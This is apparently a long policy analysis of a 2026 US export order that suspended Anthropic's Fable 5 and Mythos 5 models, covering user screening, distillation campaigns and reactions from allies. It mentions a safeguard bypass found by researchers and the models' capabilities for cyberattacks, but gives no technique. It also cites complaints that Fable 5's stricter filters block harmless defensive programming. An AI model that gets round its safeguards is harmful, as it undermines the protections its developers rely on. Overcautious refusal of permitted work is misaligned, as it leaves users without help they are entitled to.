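The FRONTIER Act is the most developed proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the July version would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers. Trahan argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". She has since revised the bill, but it still sets no binding federal safety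 standards, so a developer might know which agency would judge its model but not what standards the model had to meet.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a true licensing system, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials would have to take legal responsibility for a decision like the one on GPT-5.6, instead of making a request and later denying that they had granted anything. The requirement could delay releases, including those of models that turn out to be harmless.

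The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could follow a model throughout its development instead of seeing it for 30 days at the end. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, about thirty times as long as the Anthropic dispute lasted.

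Approval before release would not necessarily have prevented that dispute. Officials had reportedly tested and approved Fable 5, but Amazon's researchers still found the bypass. A regulator would therefore also need clear powers over models already in use, such as the power to order a fix by a set date while the model stays available. Even then, Commerce could send another letter like the one of 12 June unless Congress or a court limited its export control powers.

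## Screening users by country, ownership and identity

OpenAI and Anthropic were turning away foreign users long before June 2026. Both refuse to serve users in certain countries, and Anthropic also refuses companies elsewhere if owners in those countries control them. Because these rules mostly depend on where a user is and who owns the user's employer, they were of little use to Anthropic on 12 June, when it needed to know users' nationality.

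### Supported countries

OpenAI lists only the countries where it supports its programming interface (API), and any country not on the list is unsupported. In mid-2026, Afghanistan was on the list and Belarus was not. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were all missing in 2024, according to Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024). Anthropic also uses a list of supported countries. According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), the May and November 2026 versions were identical, and neither included Russia or China.

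OpenAI had a policy on which countries it supported before it strictly enforced that policy. In June 2024 it sent memos to developers in China, and from 9 July it blocked API traffic from unsupported places. Its spokeswoman referred to "additional steps to block API traffic" from regions where the company did not support access (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). OpenAI now warns in *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* that it may block or suspend an account if someone uses it, or offers access to it, from an unsupported country.

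American sanctions forbid most services to Iran and North Korea, but no US export rule required OpenAI to block all of China, because BIS had treated cloud computing as outside its regulations since 2009.

A provider can infer a user's location from their network address, phone number and payment card. The network address shows where a connection seems to come from, but an ordinary virtual private network (VPN) can disguise it, as the R Street Institute points out. In late 2025, Anthropic required a phone number from a supported location, according to its help page *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*. Anthropic also checks a card's billing address against its list of supported locations, and OpenAI blocks customers who use a payment method from an unsupported country.

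These checks are quick and cheap, and they use information that most online services already collect. But they also block people the provider does not want to exclude. A Chinese student in Boston may be turned away because she pays with her parents' Chinese bank card. An American visiting Shanghai may lose access while he is there, and OpenAI acknowledges that he may still see the error after he returns home and advises customers in this situation to clear their browser's cookies.

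Combining country, ownership and identity checks hurts honest users more predictably than dishonest ones. If each check wrongly rejects 1 percent of legitimate users, for unrelated reasons, the three together reject nearly 3 percent. But someone in Shanghai who buys access from a reseller avoids all three.

### Ownership

A country block does not stop a Chinese company from opening an account through its Singapore subsidiary. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) addresses this by excluding organisations controlled by owners in unsupported regions, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* calls it the first policy of its kind from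 a major American AI company.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. First, a subsidiary abroad might use Claude to build something that ends up with the military, because Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. Second, the subsidiary might distil Claude to improve a competing model. Both concerns are reasonable, but no law required Anthropic's rule. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued later that month, covers only companies whose owners are on the Entity List or certain other US restriction lists, whereas Anthropic excludes any company with a Chinese majority owner.

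The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, and Anthropic describes it as a clarification. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that it covers organisations incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, and those controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there. Meduza adds that employees of a company registered in such a region may not use Claude even if they live elsewhere. For an employee in Berlin, access therefore depends on whether the company is registered in Russia or Germany, regardless of the employee's own nationality.

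The rule can exclude many people who have nothing to do with the Chinese state. Volvo Cars is a Swedish manufacturer with tens of thousands of employees, but Geely of Hangzhou has long held a large majority of its shares. As worded, the rule bars a Volvo engineer in Gothenburg from using Claude at work.

A provider can also easily miss a company that the rule covers. When Anthropic verifies a business, it asks for the legal name, address and registration number, according to *Identity verification on Claude*. The number can be looked up in a public register, but Delaware's register does not list shareholders, and others may show only the next company in a chain of owners. Following every chain would be expensive for a provider with thousands of small business accounts, unlike for a data centre with a few large customers. An employee who signs up with a private email address may also never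 mention a company.

Anthropic makes up for some of this by contract. Its *Commercial Terms* bind the customer and the customer's users to its policy on supported regions. This gives Anthropic grounds to close an account for a breach, but it must first learn of the breach.

### Identity documents

Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026, two months before the order. In June a company spokesman said the checks applied to a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Anthropic now says it may also ask for documents when users try to use certain capabilities or during routine checks.

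A user needs an original government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies or digital driving licences. An outside company, Persona, collects and keeps the images. Anthropic says that it can look at them when needed, for example to decide an appeal, but does not copy them or use them to train models. The check is quick if it works. A user whose photograph is blurred or whose passport has expired has to try again, and a user who runs out of attempts has to write to Anthropic and wait.

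The risk to privacy is greater. SC Media reports that the process can involve a template of the user's facial geometry, and people cannot replace their face as they would a stolen password. The check also links a real name to an account that may contain questions about an illness, a divorce or a criminal charge.

In 2025, OpenAI began requiring an identity document from organisations that wanted to use its most advanced models through the API. It accepted documents from supported countries. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which made it harder to open many accounts under one name.

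In October 2026, users with Russian passports began to report that Anthropic had closed their accounts right after verification. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen who lives in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa. He had paid for his subscription two days earlier. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported the same thing. One of them published a letter in which Anthropic's security team cited a usage policy breach without saying what he had done.

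Anthropic's written policy does not mention nationality, and Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that the company has not confirmed nationality as the cause. Reports about Chinese passports are mixed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) mentions a user who passed a check on 31 October but lost the account after a second check on 12 November, and others who kept their access.

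These reports come from people who were angry enough to post, and users who pass a check rarely write about it. Anthropic also checks accounts that it suspects were used from an unsupported country or to resell access, so some of the people who complained may have broken its rules. By 12 November, it had not published the number of checks or closures. Still, the reports would make sense if Anthropic were treating a Russian passport as evidence that the user lives in Russia. A passport doesn't show where its holder lives, so the Russian in New Zealand would need a visa or a lease to prove residence there, but the published instructions don't list either document.

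### Why nationality is harder to check than location

Every request comes from a network address, so a provider always has at least a rough idea of the user's location, but it has no similar evidence of nationality. The R Street Institute notes that providers do not ask for nationality at registration, and that an American can pass a model's answers on to a foreigner anyway.

Asking users for documents only partly solves the problem. Under the EAR's definition, a provider obeying the June order would have had to identify American citizens, permanent residents and protected persons. An ordinary American driving licence does not show that someone belongs to one of these groups, because states issue licences to foreigners who live there. A passport shows citizenship, but roughly half of Americans do not have a valid one. Most could find a birth certificate, but it has no photograph, so it would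 not pass Anthropic's current check.

A provider that checks passports can wrongly reject or wrongly admit people with several citizenships. If a rule bars foreigners in general, the provider would wrongly reject a woman born in Boston to French parents who carries only her French passport. If a rule bars only Russians, a man with Russian and Israeli citizenship can show his Israeli passport, which does not reveal his Russian citizenship. The EAR count the most recent citizenship, so the provider would also need to know when he acquired each one, which a passport does not record.

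A user's immigration status can also change. A provider that checked a Canadian's passport only once would keep excluding her after she got a green card, until she reported the change.

Business accounts are even harder to screen because the provider cannot see who is typing. OpenAI's 2024 block gave an early example, in a case that involved only location. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who received a warning about traffic from unsupported regions and wanted to comply. He had a separate API key for each project and could not tell which of them the traffic was coming through. OpenAI could detect the traffic but could not identify who was sending it.

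### Certification by employers

American employers must record on a form whether each new employee is a citizen, a permanent resident or a foreigner with permission to work. A company could use these records to decide who may use a restricted model, then send the provider a signed statement that nobody else will use it. Of these methods, this one requires the least personal information, because the provider would not have to see anyone's passport.

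The employment form does not quite match the export rules, though. The form puts refugees and people with asylum in the same category as other foreigners with permission to work, but the EAR treats them as protected persons. A company that relied on the form alone would exclude them by mistake.

The amount of work depends on how many systems use the model. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find out which users, business units and countries had access to the two Anthropic models, and whether foreign employees, contractors or affiliates could reach them through other software. It also suggests recording when the company stopped access and what it used instead. A bank that has built the model into its coding tools, customer service and document search may need weeks just to find every connection.

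Certification fails if the employer lies or makes a mistake, or if colleagues share a login. It also doesn't cover the millions of people who use chatbots through personal accounts.

### Resellers and intermediaries

A user whom a provider has excluded can still buy access through an intermediary. The intermediary may be an ordinary business, such as a platform that offers models from several developers, or one that exists mainly to get around the restrictions. In both cases the provider sees the intermediary's location, payment card and company documents, which may all pass the provider's checks.

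OpenAI has begun to deal with the first kind. Since 20 November 2026, third-party platforms that connect users directly to its models have had to pass a review, according to EconoTimes. They must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. OpenAI still depends on what the platforms find and report, but there are fewer platforms to check than users.

Officials are more worried about the second kind, because they believe that Chinese developers use it to distil American models. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to Chinese laboratories (Lawfare). That averages about 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer might send that many in a few weeks, so a limit on each account would have caught little unless it also stopped ordinary customers. In an April White House memo on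 the practice, the science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that models built this way might not keep up as American companies got better at stopping it (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, published by the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They also said that the companies spread their requests over several providers and routes so that no single provider would see the whole campaign, and they called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work.

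The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. R1 came out in January 2025, before either of them. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but then the agencies' dates are wrong. The agencies also write that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, though SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) observes that they present no direct evidence for this. These problems cast little doubt on the existence of the campaigns, which the American companies had reported separately.

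The agencies recommend that providers look for unusual patterns of use, share what they find with one another, and subtly alter their answers to accounts they suspect. A provider might, for example, give less detailed reasoning without telling the customer. SecureWorld points out that a large business or a team running benchmarks can look much like a distillation campaign. Such a customer cannot appeal against worse answers if it does not know it is getting them, whereas the student in Boston at least sees an error message under the country block. SecureWorld also notes that the agencies do not say who would organise information sharing among competitors or protect them legally for taking part.

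### How much does distillation explain?

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is attractive because a team pays for a difficult answer once and can then use it in training repeatedly.

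A project of that size is almost impossible to notice for a provider that looks for unusual volume, since one person could collect 5,000 answers in a few months of steady use. The answers are then an ordinary file that anyone can copy, and closing the account does not affect it. An earlier Reuters review, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that researchers linked to the Chinese military had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. These researchers are among the most obvious targets of the country blocks.

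American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July 2026. The Americans warned that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side replied that distillation is a standard technique in AI development and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is a standard technique, as the American agencies largely acknowledge, and it is not illegal in itself. However, OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models in their terms of service, so a developer that does this anyway is breaking a contract. The two governments disagree about whether doing it on a large scale through false accounts is worse than a breach of contract.

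They also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and no public estimate appears to separate the factors. According to Reuters, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But a developer can benefit from reproducing only some of those abilities. If it wants a good programming assistant, the model's answers to programming questions may be enough.

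### Proposals for better checks

Recent research suggests improvements to parts of the screening process, although much of it concerns banks and chip exporters rather than AI providers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that exporters, or accredited auditors, check customers' statements against local business registers and screen customers against the government's lists. The main weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that automated screening depends on the quality of its data and may miss a customer hidden behind a complicated corporate structure.

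Screening individuals by name can flag many innocent people. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) explains that when a bank compares its customers with sanctions lists, almost all of the matches are false, because many people share common names and transliterated names have several spellings. Suppose a provider has 100 million users, and one in a thousand has a name resembling one on a list. It would get 100,000 matches, and if 50 were real, its staff would have to clear about 2,000 innocent people for each real match. The paper tests whether open-weight models, which a bank can run without sending customer data elsewhere, could clear the false matches. Even a model that did this perfectly would not establish nationality, since someone named Ivan Petrov may be Russian, Bulgarian or American.

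The same paper describes a safeguard that AI providers might copy. From July 2027, EU rules against money laundering will require "meaningful human intervention" when banks use automated systems to refuse a customer, and the customer will be able to get an explanation and challenge the decision. The user in Georgia received a letter saying that staff had reviewed his case, but he was given no explanation he could use in an appeal.

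A government could also check identity itself and tell the provider only the result. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese national system for AI agents in which the police ministry verifies a person once, including by a facial check, and passes on a reference instead of the person's biometric data. An American version might tell Anthropic only that an account belongs to a US citizen, permanent resident or protected person, which would keep passports out of private databases. But the paper notes that the Chinese state can still work out who is behind a reference, and that only policy and legal process limit when it does so. It also notes that people whom the facial check fails to recognise cannot get the credential, and that such failures are more common in some demographic groups.

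### Obeying a nationality order without a shutdown

A provider that received another order like the one in June could block the model by default and open it only to people who had already shown that they were citizens, permanent residents or protected persons. It would then not have to identify every foreigner, but it would need a record of that status on each account before the order arrived. Anthropic had a document check in June, but used it on only a small number of accounts, to deal with suspicious behaviour.

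Collecting the records afterwards would be slow. If 30 million Americans applied and the software could decide all but 2 percent of the cases, people would have to review the remaining 600,000. At ten minutes each, that would take 100,000 hours, or two weeks for a staff of 1,250.

For business customers, the provider would need signed certificates, and the customer's software would have to mark each request that comes from a permitted user. Cloud companies that resell the model would have to pass that mark along. The provider would have to refuse unmarked requests. These would include requests from automated agents until someone decided whose nationality counts when an agent works for a team of mixed nationalities.

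The provider would also need a written statement from BIS of what proof is good enough, and an assurance that it would not be penalized each time someone deceived it. Without these, even a provider with an excellent check might prefer to disable the model.

Collecting documents from every user in advance would be very intrusive, and the order it prepares for may never come. A voluntary scheme would be less intrusive. A hospital that depends on the model would have good reason to certify its staff beforehand, while someone who uses it to plan holidays could choose not to submit a passport and accept that they might lose access for a few weeks.

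## Effects on customers, allies and rivals

Commerce's order kept Fable 5 from the public for 18 days. Nobody has shown publicly that it prevented an attack in that time, but it may still have been useful, since prevented attacks rarely leave evidence. The security benefit depends on what hostile users could have done with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and on whether they could have done the same with other models.

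### The case for stopping access first

Loveless calls a fast, sweeping suspension the conservative choice because the government stops access first and argues about the technical merits later. Officials can restore access to a model that turns out to be harmless, as they did at the end of June, but they cannot undo the damage if a hostile intelligence service uses a dangerous model to break into a power company.

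Officials had reason to worry about the model that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. American allies were also concerned about such abilities. In *The AI Kill Switch*, the newsletter writer saanyaojha mentions a joint warning by Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States about models capable of sophisticated cyberattacks.

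A small chance of a very costly attack can justify an expensive shutdown. Suppose, for illustration, that an outage costs customers $500 million and that leaving the model up carries a 2 percent chance of an attack that does $50 billion of damage:

0.02 × $50 billion = $1 billion

The shutdown then prevents damage worth twice its cost. But if the attackers could do the same thing with another model nine times out of ten, the shutdown prevents only a tenth of the expected damage, or $100 million, which is less than its cost.

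The argument for speed also weakened after the first few days of the shutdown. By the third week, Anthropic, Amazon and the government had already spent two weeks going through the evidence.

### What Anthropic's comparison test shows

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon researchers' report. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the one attack the report demonstrated. The company names eight models: its Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8; OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5; and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

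Kimi K2.7 matters most for export policy because its weights are public. A foreign intelligence service could already run a private copy, and Commerce could not prevent that by writing to an American company.

The test is good evidence that the report did not reveal an ability unique to Fable 5, but it provides little evidence about harder tasks, because models of very different ability can all complete an easy one. Anthropic also gave no success rates, so a model that reproduced the demonstration once in fifty attempts may have counted the same as one that reproduced it every time.

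Anthropic says the technique unlocked only requests that Fable 5's cautious safeguards had blocked as a safety margin. A different technique might unlock requests beyond that margin. The company concedes that probably no model can be made fully resistant, and claims only that nobody had found a universal bypass by 30 June.

The test is even weaker evidence about Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable 5 could write a "proof of concept", but that only Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, could turn one into a fully autonomous attack. A proof of concept shows how a flaw might be exploited, and security teams also use it to understand what they need to fix. Stamos's distinction makes Fable 5 look less dangerous but supports the government's concern about Mythos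 5, although Anthropic offered that model only to vetted organisations.

Anthropic had an interest in the result because it wanted its products back, and it chose the models and ran the test itself. Some outside evidence supports the result. Katie Moussouris runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. In mid-June, she wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the researchers' paper. She concluded that the requests were ordinary defensive work and that other models had almost all the same abilities or soon would. But Anthropic had given her the paper and asked for her opinion, and she did not publish a test of her own.

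The government did not treat similar models alike. The R Street Institute points out that the government imposed no such controls on GPT-5.5, although the bypass technique worked on that model too. Officials could answer that a bypass is more dangerous on a stronger model, but they have not published the evaluation that would support this.

### Businesses that had built on Fable 5

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 only three days after making it public, so few companies can have come to depend on it. One exception was Legion LegalTech, which told a court that the model was integral to its platform. Most customers probably only had to do the work of switching back to Opus 4.8 and accept its lower quality.

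According to Fortune (2026), Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to the model. He did not say how many were affected or what they had been using it for. A founder quoted in TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* concluded that he should rely less on AI and have contingency plans.

Anthropic's own loss from the suspension is hard to measure. *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, a Weiss Ratings investor newsletter, notes that two figures for the company's revenue rate, taken about two and a half months apart, cannot isolate the suspension's effect. Revenue could have grown strongly over that period and still been lower than it would have been without the order.

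After Commerce lifted the controls, the forecaster FutureSearch raised its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's valuation 90 days ahead from about $627 billion to around $720 billion, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. By these estimates, the order had mainly lowered the company's valuation in the pessimistic case. The figures are predictions from one forecaster's financial model, not measured losses.

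Anthropic warned in its prospectus for selling shares to the public that government actions could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that customers have left.

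### Security teams without their best tool

The loudest complaints came from cybersecurity defenders. Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, and its signatories included security leaders from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. The letter had more than 40 signatures on the Sunday evening after the order and nearly 150 by Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

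Camille Stewart Gloster, a deputy national cyber director under President Biden, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that many companies with early access to Mythos were using it to find flaws and test their defences. In her view, they had only a short time to prepare before attackers learned to make full use of advanced AI, and the order left them even less time.

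The European Union also lost time. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that in early June the EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The order came shortly afterwards and barred users like ENISA.

Nobody appears to have counted the flaws that went unfixed because of these losses. The German Marshall Fund says the average time to fix a flaw fell by roughly 47 percent in 2025 as AI scanning spread. This suggests AI helps defenders a great deal, but the improvement came before both restricted models, so it doesn't show how much those models added.

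The outage only delayed most teams' work. For example, a team that finds 20 flaws a week with Fable 5 and 12 with Opus 4.8 would find about 20 fewer over the 18 days, but it could find the rest once Fable 5 returned. The delay does lasting harm if an attacker uses one of those flaws first, which is more likely if attackers have good tools. Stamos said that Chinese groups were already using and stockpiling such flaws, which would make even a short delay dangerous.

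The stricter safeguards on Fable 5 may hinder defenders more in the long run than the order did, because they remain in place after it ended. Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not fix the reported behaviour without making the model worse for defence. Anthropic blocked the behaviour, but the new filter also stops more harmless programming work. After the models returned, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

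Moussouris also compares the order with an earlier mistake in export control. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added "intrusion software" to their list. They worded the control so broadly that it covered people who report flaws or respond to attacks. Moussouris helped renegotiate it, and after several years the negotiators won exemptions for defensive work. The precedent supports her warning about broad controls, but it also shows that governments can restrict a hacking tool while exempting its defensive uses. Commerce did something similar on 26 June, when it restored selected organisations' access to Mythos 5.

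Some of the gloomier predictions have not come true. Moussouris wrote on X that developers could not release any new frontier models if this was the administration's approach, but OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, after a delay. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), expected the two sides to resolve their dispute within 48 hours and repeat it six weeks later. The dispute lasted much longer, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a second similar order by early December.

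An anonymous lawyer told Bloomberg Government that developers might lose any reason to cooperate with official testing. Anthropic instead promised to cooperate more, but the Commerce Department had reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments. The promise is therefore weak evidence of what developers would do if they felt free to refuse.

### Foreign researchers in American laboratories

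The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so until 30 June a French researcher in San Francisco who had helped train Fable 5 could not legally use it without a licence.

The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, said in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that European, Canadian and Asian companies had a chance to recruit such people. But it acknowledged that, apart from a few companies such as Mistral and AMI Labs, France offers researchers few opportunities to work on the most advanced models. A researcher who leaves California because she might lose access to a model for 18 days could end up doing less advanced work permanently. No public figures seem to show that researchers left American laboratories because of the order.

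A longer restriction would have disrupted ordinary work in other companies too. Gloster warned that it could divide teams and push people towards "less transparent" workarounds. For example, a foreign engineer might ask an American colleague to enter her prompts and send her the answers. The company's records would then show only permitted use, even though she had received the information.

Greenberg Traurig told developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls based on AI users' nationality. An employer that adopted such controls in June may have kept them in case of another order, but there is no public count of companies that did.

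### Reactions in Europe and Canada

Before the June order, European and Canadian leaders had discussed an American "kill switch" mostly as a theoretical danger. The French council cites two earlier cases of American companies withdrawing digital services. In 2019, Adobe moved to cut off Venezuela after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court has been without access to American services since 2025 because of sanctions. Both cases were narrower than the June order, which covered every foreigner, including citizens of the closest American allies.

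The European Commission's spokesman on technological sovereignty, Thomas Regnier, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the case showed why Europe needed more technology of its own (The Decoder, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). The EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, called for cooperation and described Europe as an economic opportunity rather than a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*).

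Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reacted more mildly than many others. He told reporters that "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation", but that it would be wrong not to learn from it and diversify (Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026)).

France responded fastest. On 16 June, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the civil service would adopt an assistant built on Mistral's models. He cited the loss of Anthropic's models as a reason for France to have its own tools, and said it could not rely on "the goodwill of certain partners" (Bergen and Nussbaum, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*). The government planned to offer the assistant to one million of France's 2.6 million civil servants.

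The order probably did not cause this decision. The government had already tried the assistant with 10,000 civil servants, according to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools*, and could hardly have organised such a trial in four days. The order may have brought the announcement forward or made it easier to defend. Installation is also expected to cost only about €700,000, or 70 cents per civil servant.

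Lecornu promised another €655 million of public investment in AI on the same day. Patrick Martin, the head of the French employers' federation, said this matched France's "very limited means" (Modern Ghana's *French spies break with data-analysis giant Palantir*). For comparison, Mistral was in talks to raise money at a valuation of €20 billion, and investors had recently valued Anthropic at more than forty times that amount. Mistral's talks began before the order, so the order did not cause its higher valuation.

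Lecornu also announced that France's domestic intelligence agency would replace the American company Palantir with ChapsVision, a French firm. Palantir replied that its contract, renewed in late 2025 for several years, remained in effect. France's decision concerns data-analysis software rather than access to an AI model, so it is better evidence of general distrust than of a move away from Claude.

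The Canadian developer Cohere reported a "huge" number of enquiries. BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models* reports that many came from governments worried about their own access. The Logic notes that Cohere also used the moment to promote products that customers can run themselves. Because Cohere sells an alternative, it has an incentive to report strong interest, and the enquiries may not lead to contracts.

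By August, Mistral looked more attractive to European buyers, but it still trailed the leading American developers and relied on American technology (Nolan, 2026, *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*). A French ministry that switches from Claude to Mistral avoids the effects of another letter to Anthropic, but American controls on the chips Mistral needs could still affect it. There appear to be no published figures from after July on how much the order changed foreign usage or procurement.

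### Build models or secure access?

European researchers disagreed about what to do next. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted Europe to invest jointly in models and chips, as it once did in Airbus. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen thought Europe would need several developers of its own, because companies might stop publishing their models' weights. China's draft controls lend some support to his warning, since Chinese developers may soon need a licence to publish their most advanced models.

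Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models such as Fable 5. He proposed that Europe secure access through contracts tied to data centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. The threats would matter more than the contracts, because an ordinary contract with Anthropic cannot override an American export order. Europe would need a promise from the US government, or a way to make another cut-off damaging to the United States.

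The French council points out that hosting American services in French data centres gives France some leverage in negotiations but does not stop the provider from switching them off. Anthropic did this in Sweden when it withdrew Fable 5 from Amazon's Stockholm data centre.

France tried to negotiate for access at the G7 summit in June. It proposed a route for "trusted partners", and President Emmanuel Macron warned that cutting off allies weakened trust in American technology, according to saanyaojha.

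### Japan and the rest of Asia

There is less public evidence from Asia. Carney had earlier proposed that Japan and South Korea join Canada and European countries in sharing computing resources and using their place in the supply chain to bargain, but the June order does not appear to have been cited as a reason for any Japanese decision.

Cynthia Lee, a regional vice-president at the software firm Delinea, expected the order to affect companies in the Asia-Pacific region. She told Cyber Daily (*Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026) that companies selling to the United States might face more scrutiny over whether their products used non-American models. This could discourage them from diversifying. For example, a software company in Singapore might want a Chinese model as a backup but avoid it to keep its American customers.

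The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the restrictions helped AI development outside the United States, particularly in Asia. It also says the best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, though they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. The quality of these models would make it easier for customers to switch, but it is not evidence of how many have switched.

### Do access controls help the country that imposes them?

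A country might impose access controls to slow its rivals. The June order could add little to existing restrictions on Chinese companies, because Anthropic did not serve China or companies with Chinese majority owners. It could still have hindered Chinese developers who used false accounts to distil Claude, which means building another model from its answers. The French council thought the order was partly meant to do this, but noted that Fable 5 already slowed down when it detected such attempts.

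If Anthropic had been able to obey the order selectively, a distiller with a convincing American identity could have kept using the model. The blanket shutdown stopped that person too, so it was better at denying the model to rivals, but it also cut off every American. Either approach would have delayed rivals by at most 18 days. A permanent restriction would delay them for longer, but the country's own companies would also lose their foreign revenue for longer.

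Control over access can also give a government leverage over its allies. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the White House is using advanced models, chips and data centres as new instruments of American influence, asking partners what they can do to help America win the AI race. An ally that depends on an American model for its cyber defences may well make concessions to keep access. The June order is poor evidence of such leverage, though, because Commerce is not known to have asked allied governments for anything in return for lifting it.

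This kind of leverage also lasts only while allies have no good alternative, and every cut-off gives them a reason to find one. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, argues that the order undermined the administration's own plan to sell American AI around the world. The governments of some 46 countries are funding about 135 projects to develop their own AI. Many of these projects probably began before June, but the order gave their supporters a new argument for them.

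Cameron Kerry thinks an order that treated allies as adversaries repeated a mistake from 2013, when he was acting commerce secretary and Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. President Obama reassured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. European customers looked for local providers, and Europe's highest court later struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States.

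The comparison supports his point about trust better than his point about sales. More than a decade after Snowden's disclosures, American companies still provide most of Europe's cloud computing, because customers found no equally good replacement or thought moving was too expensive. AI customers may leave more quickly, because a company that uses Claude can often switch to another model with modest changes to its software, whereas moving years of records out of a cloud can take months.

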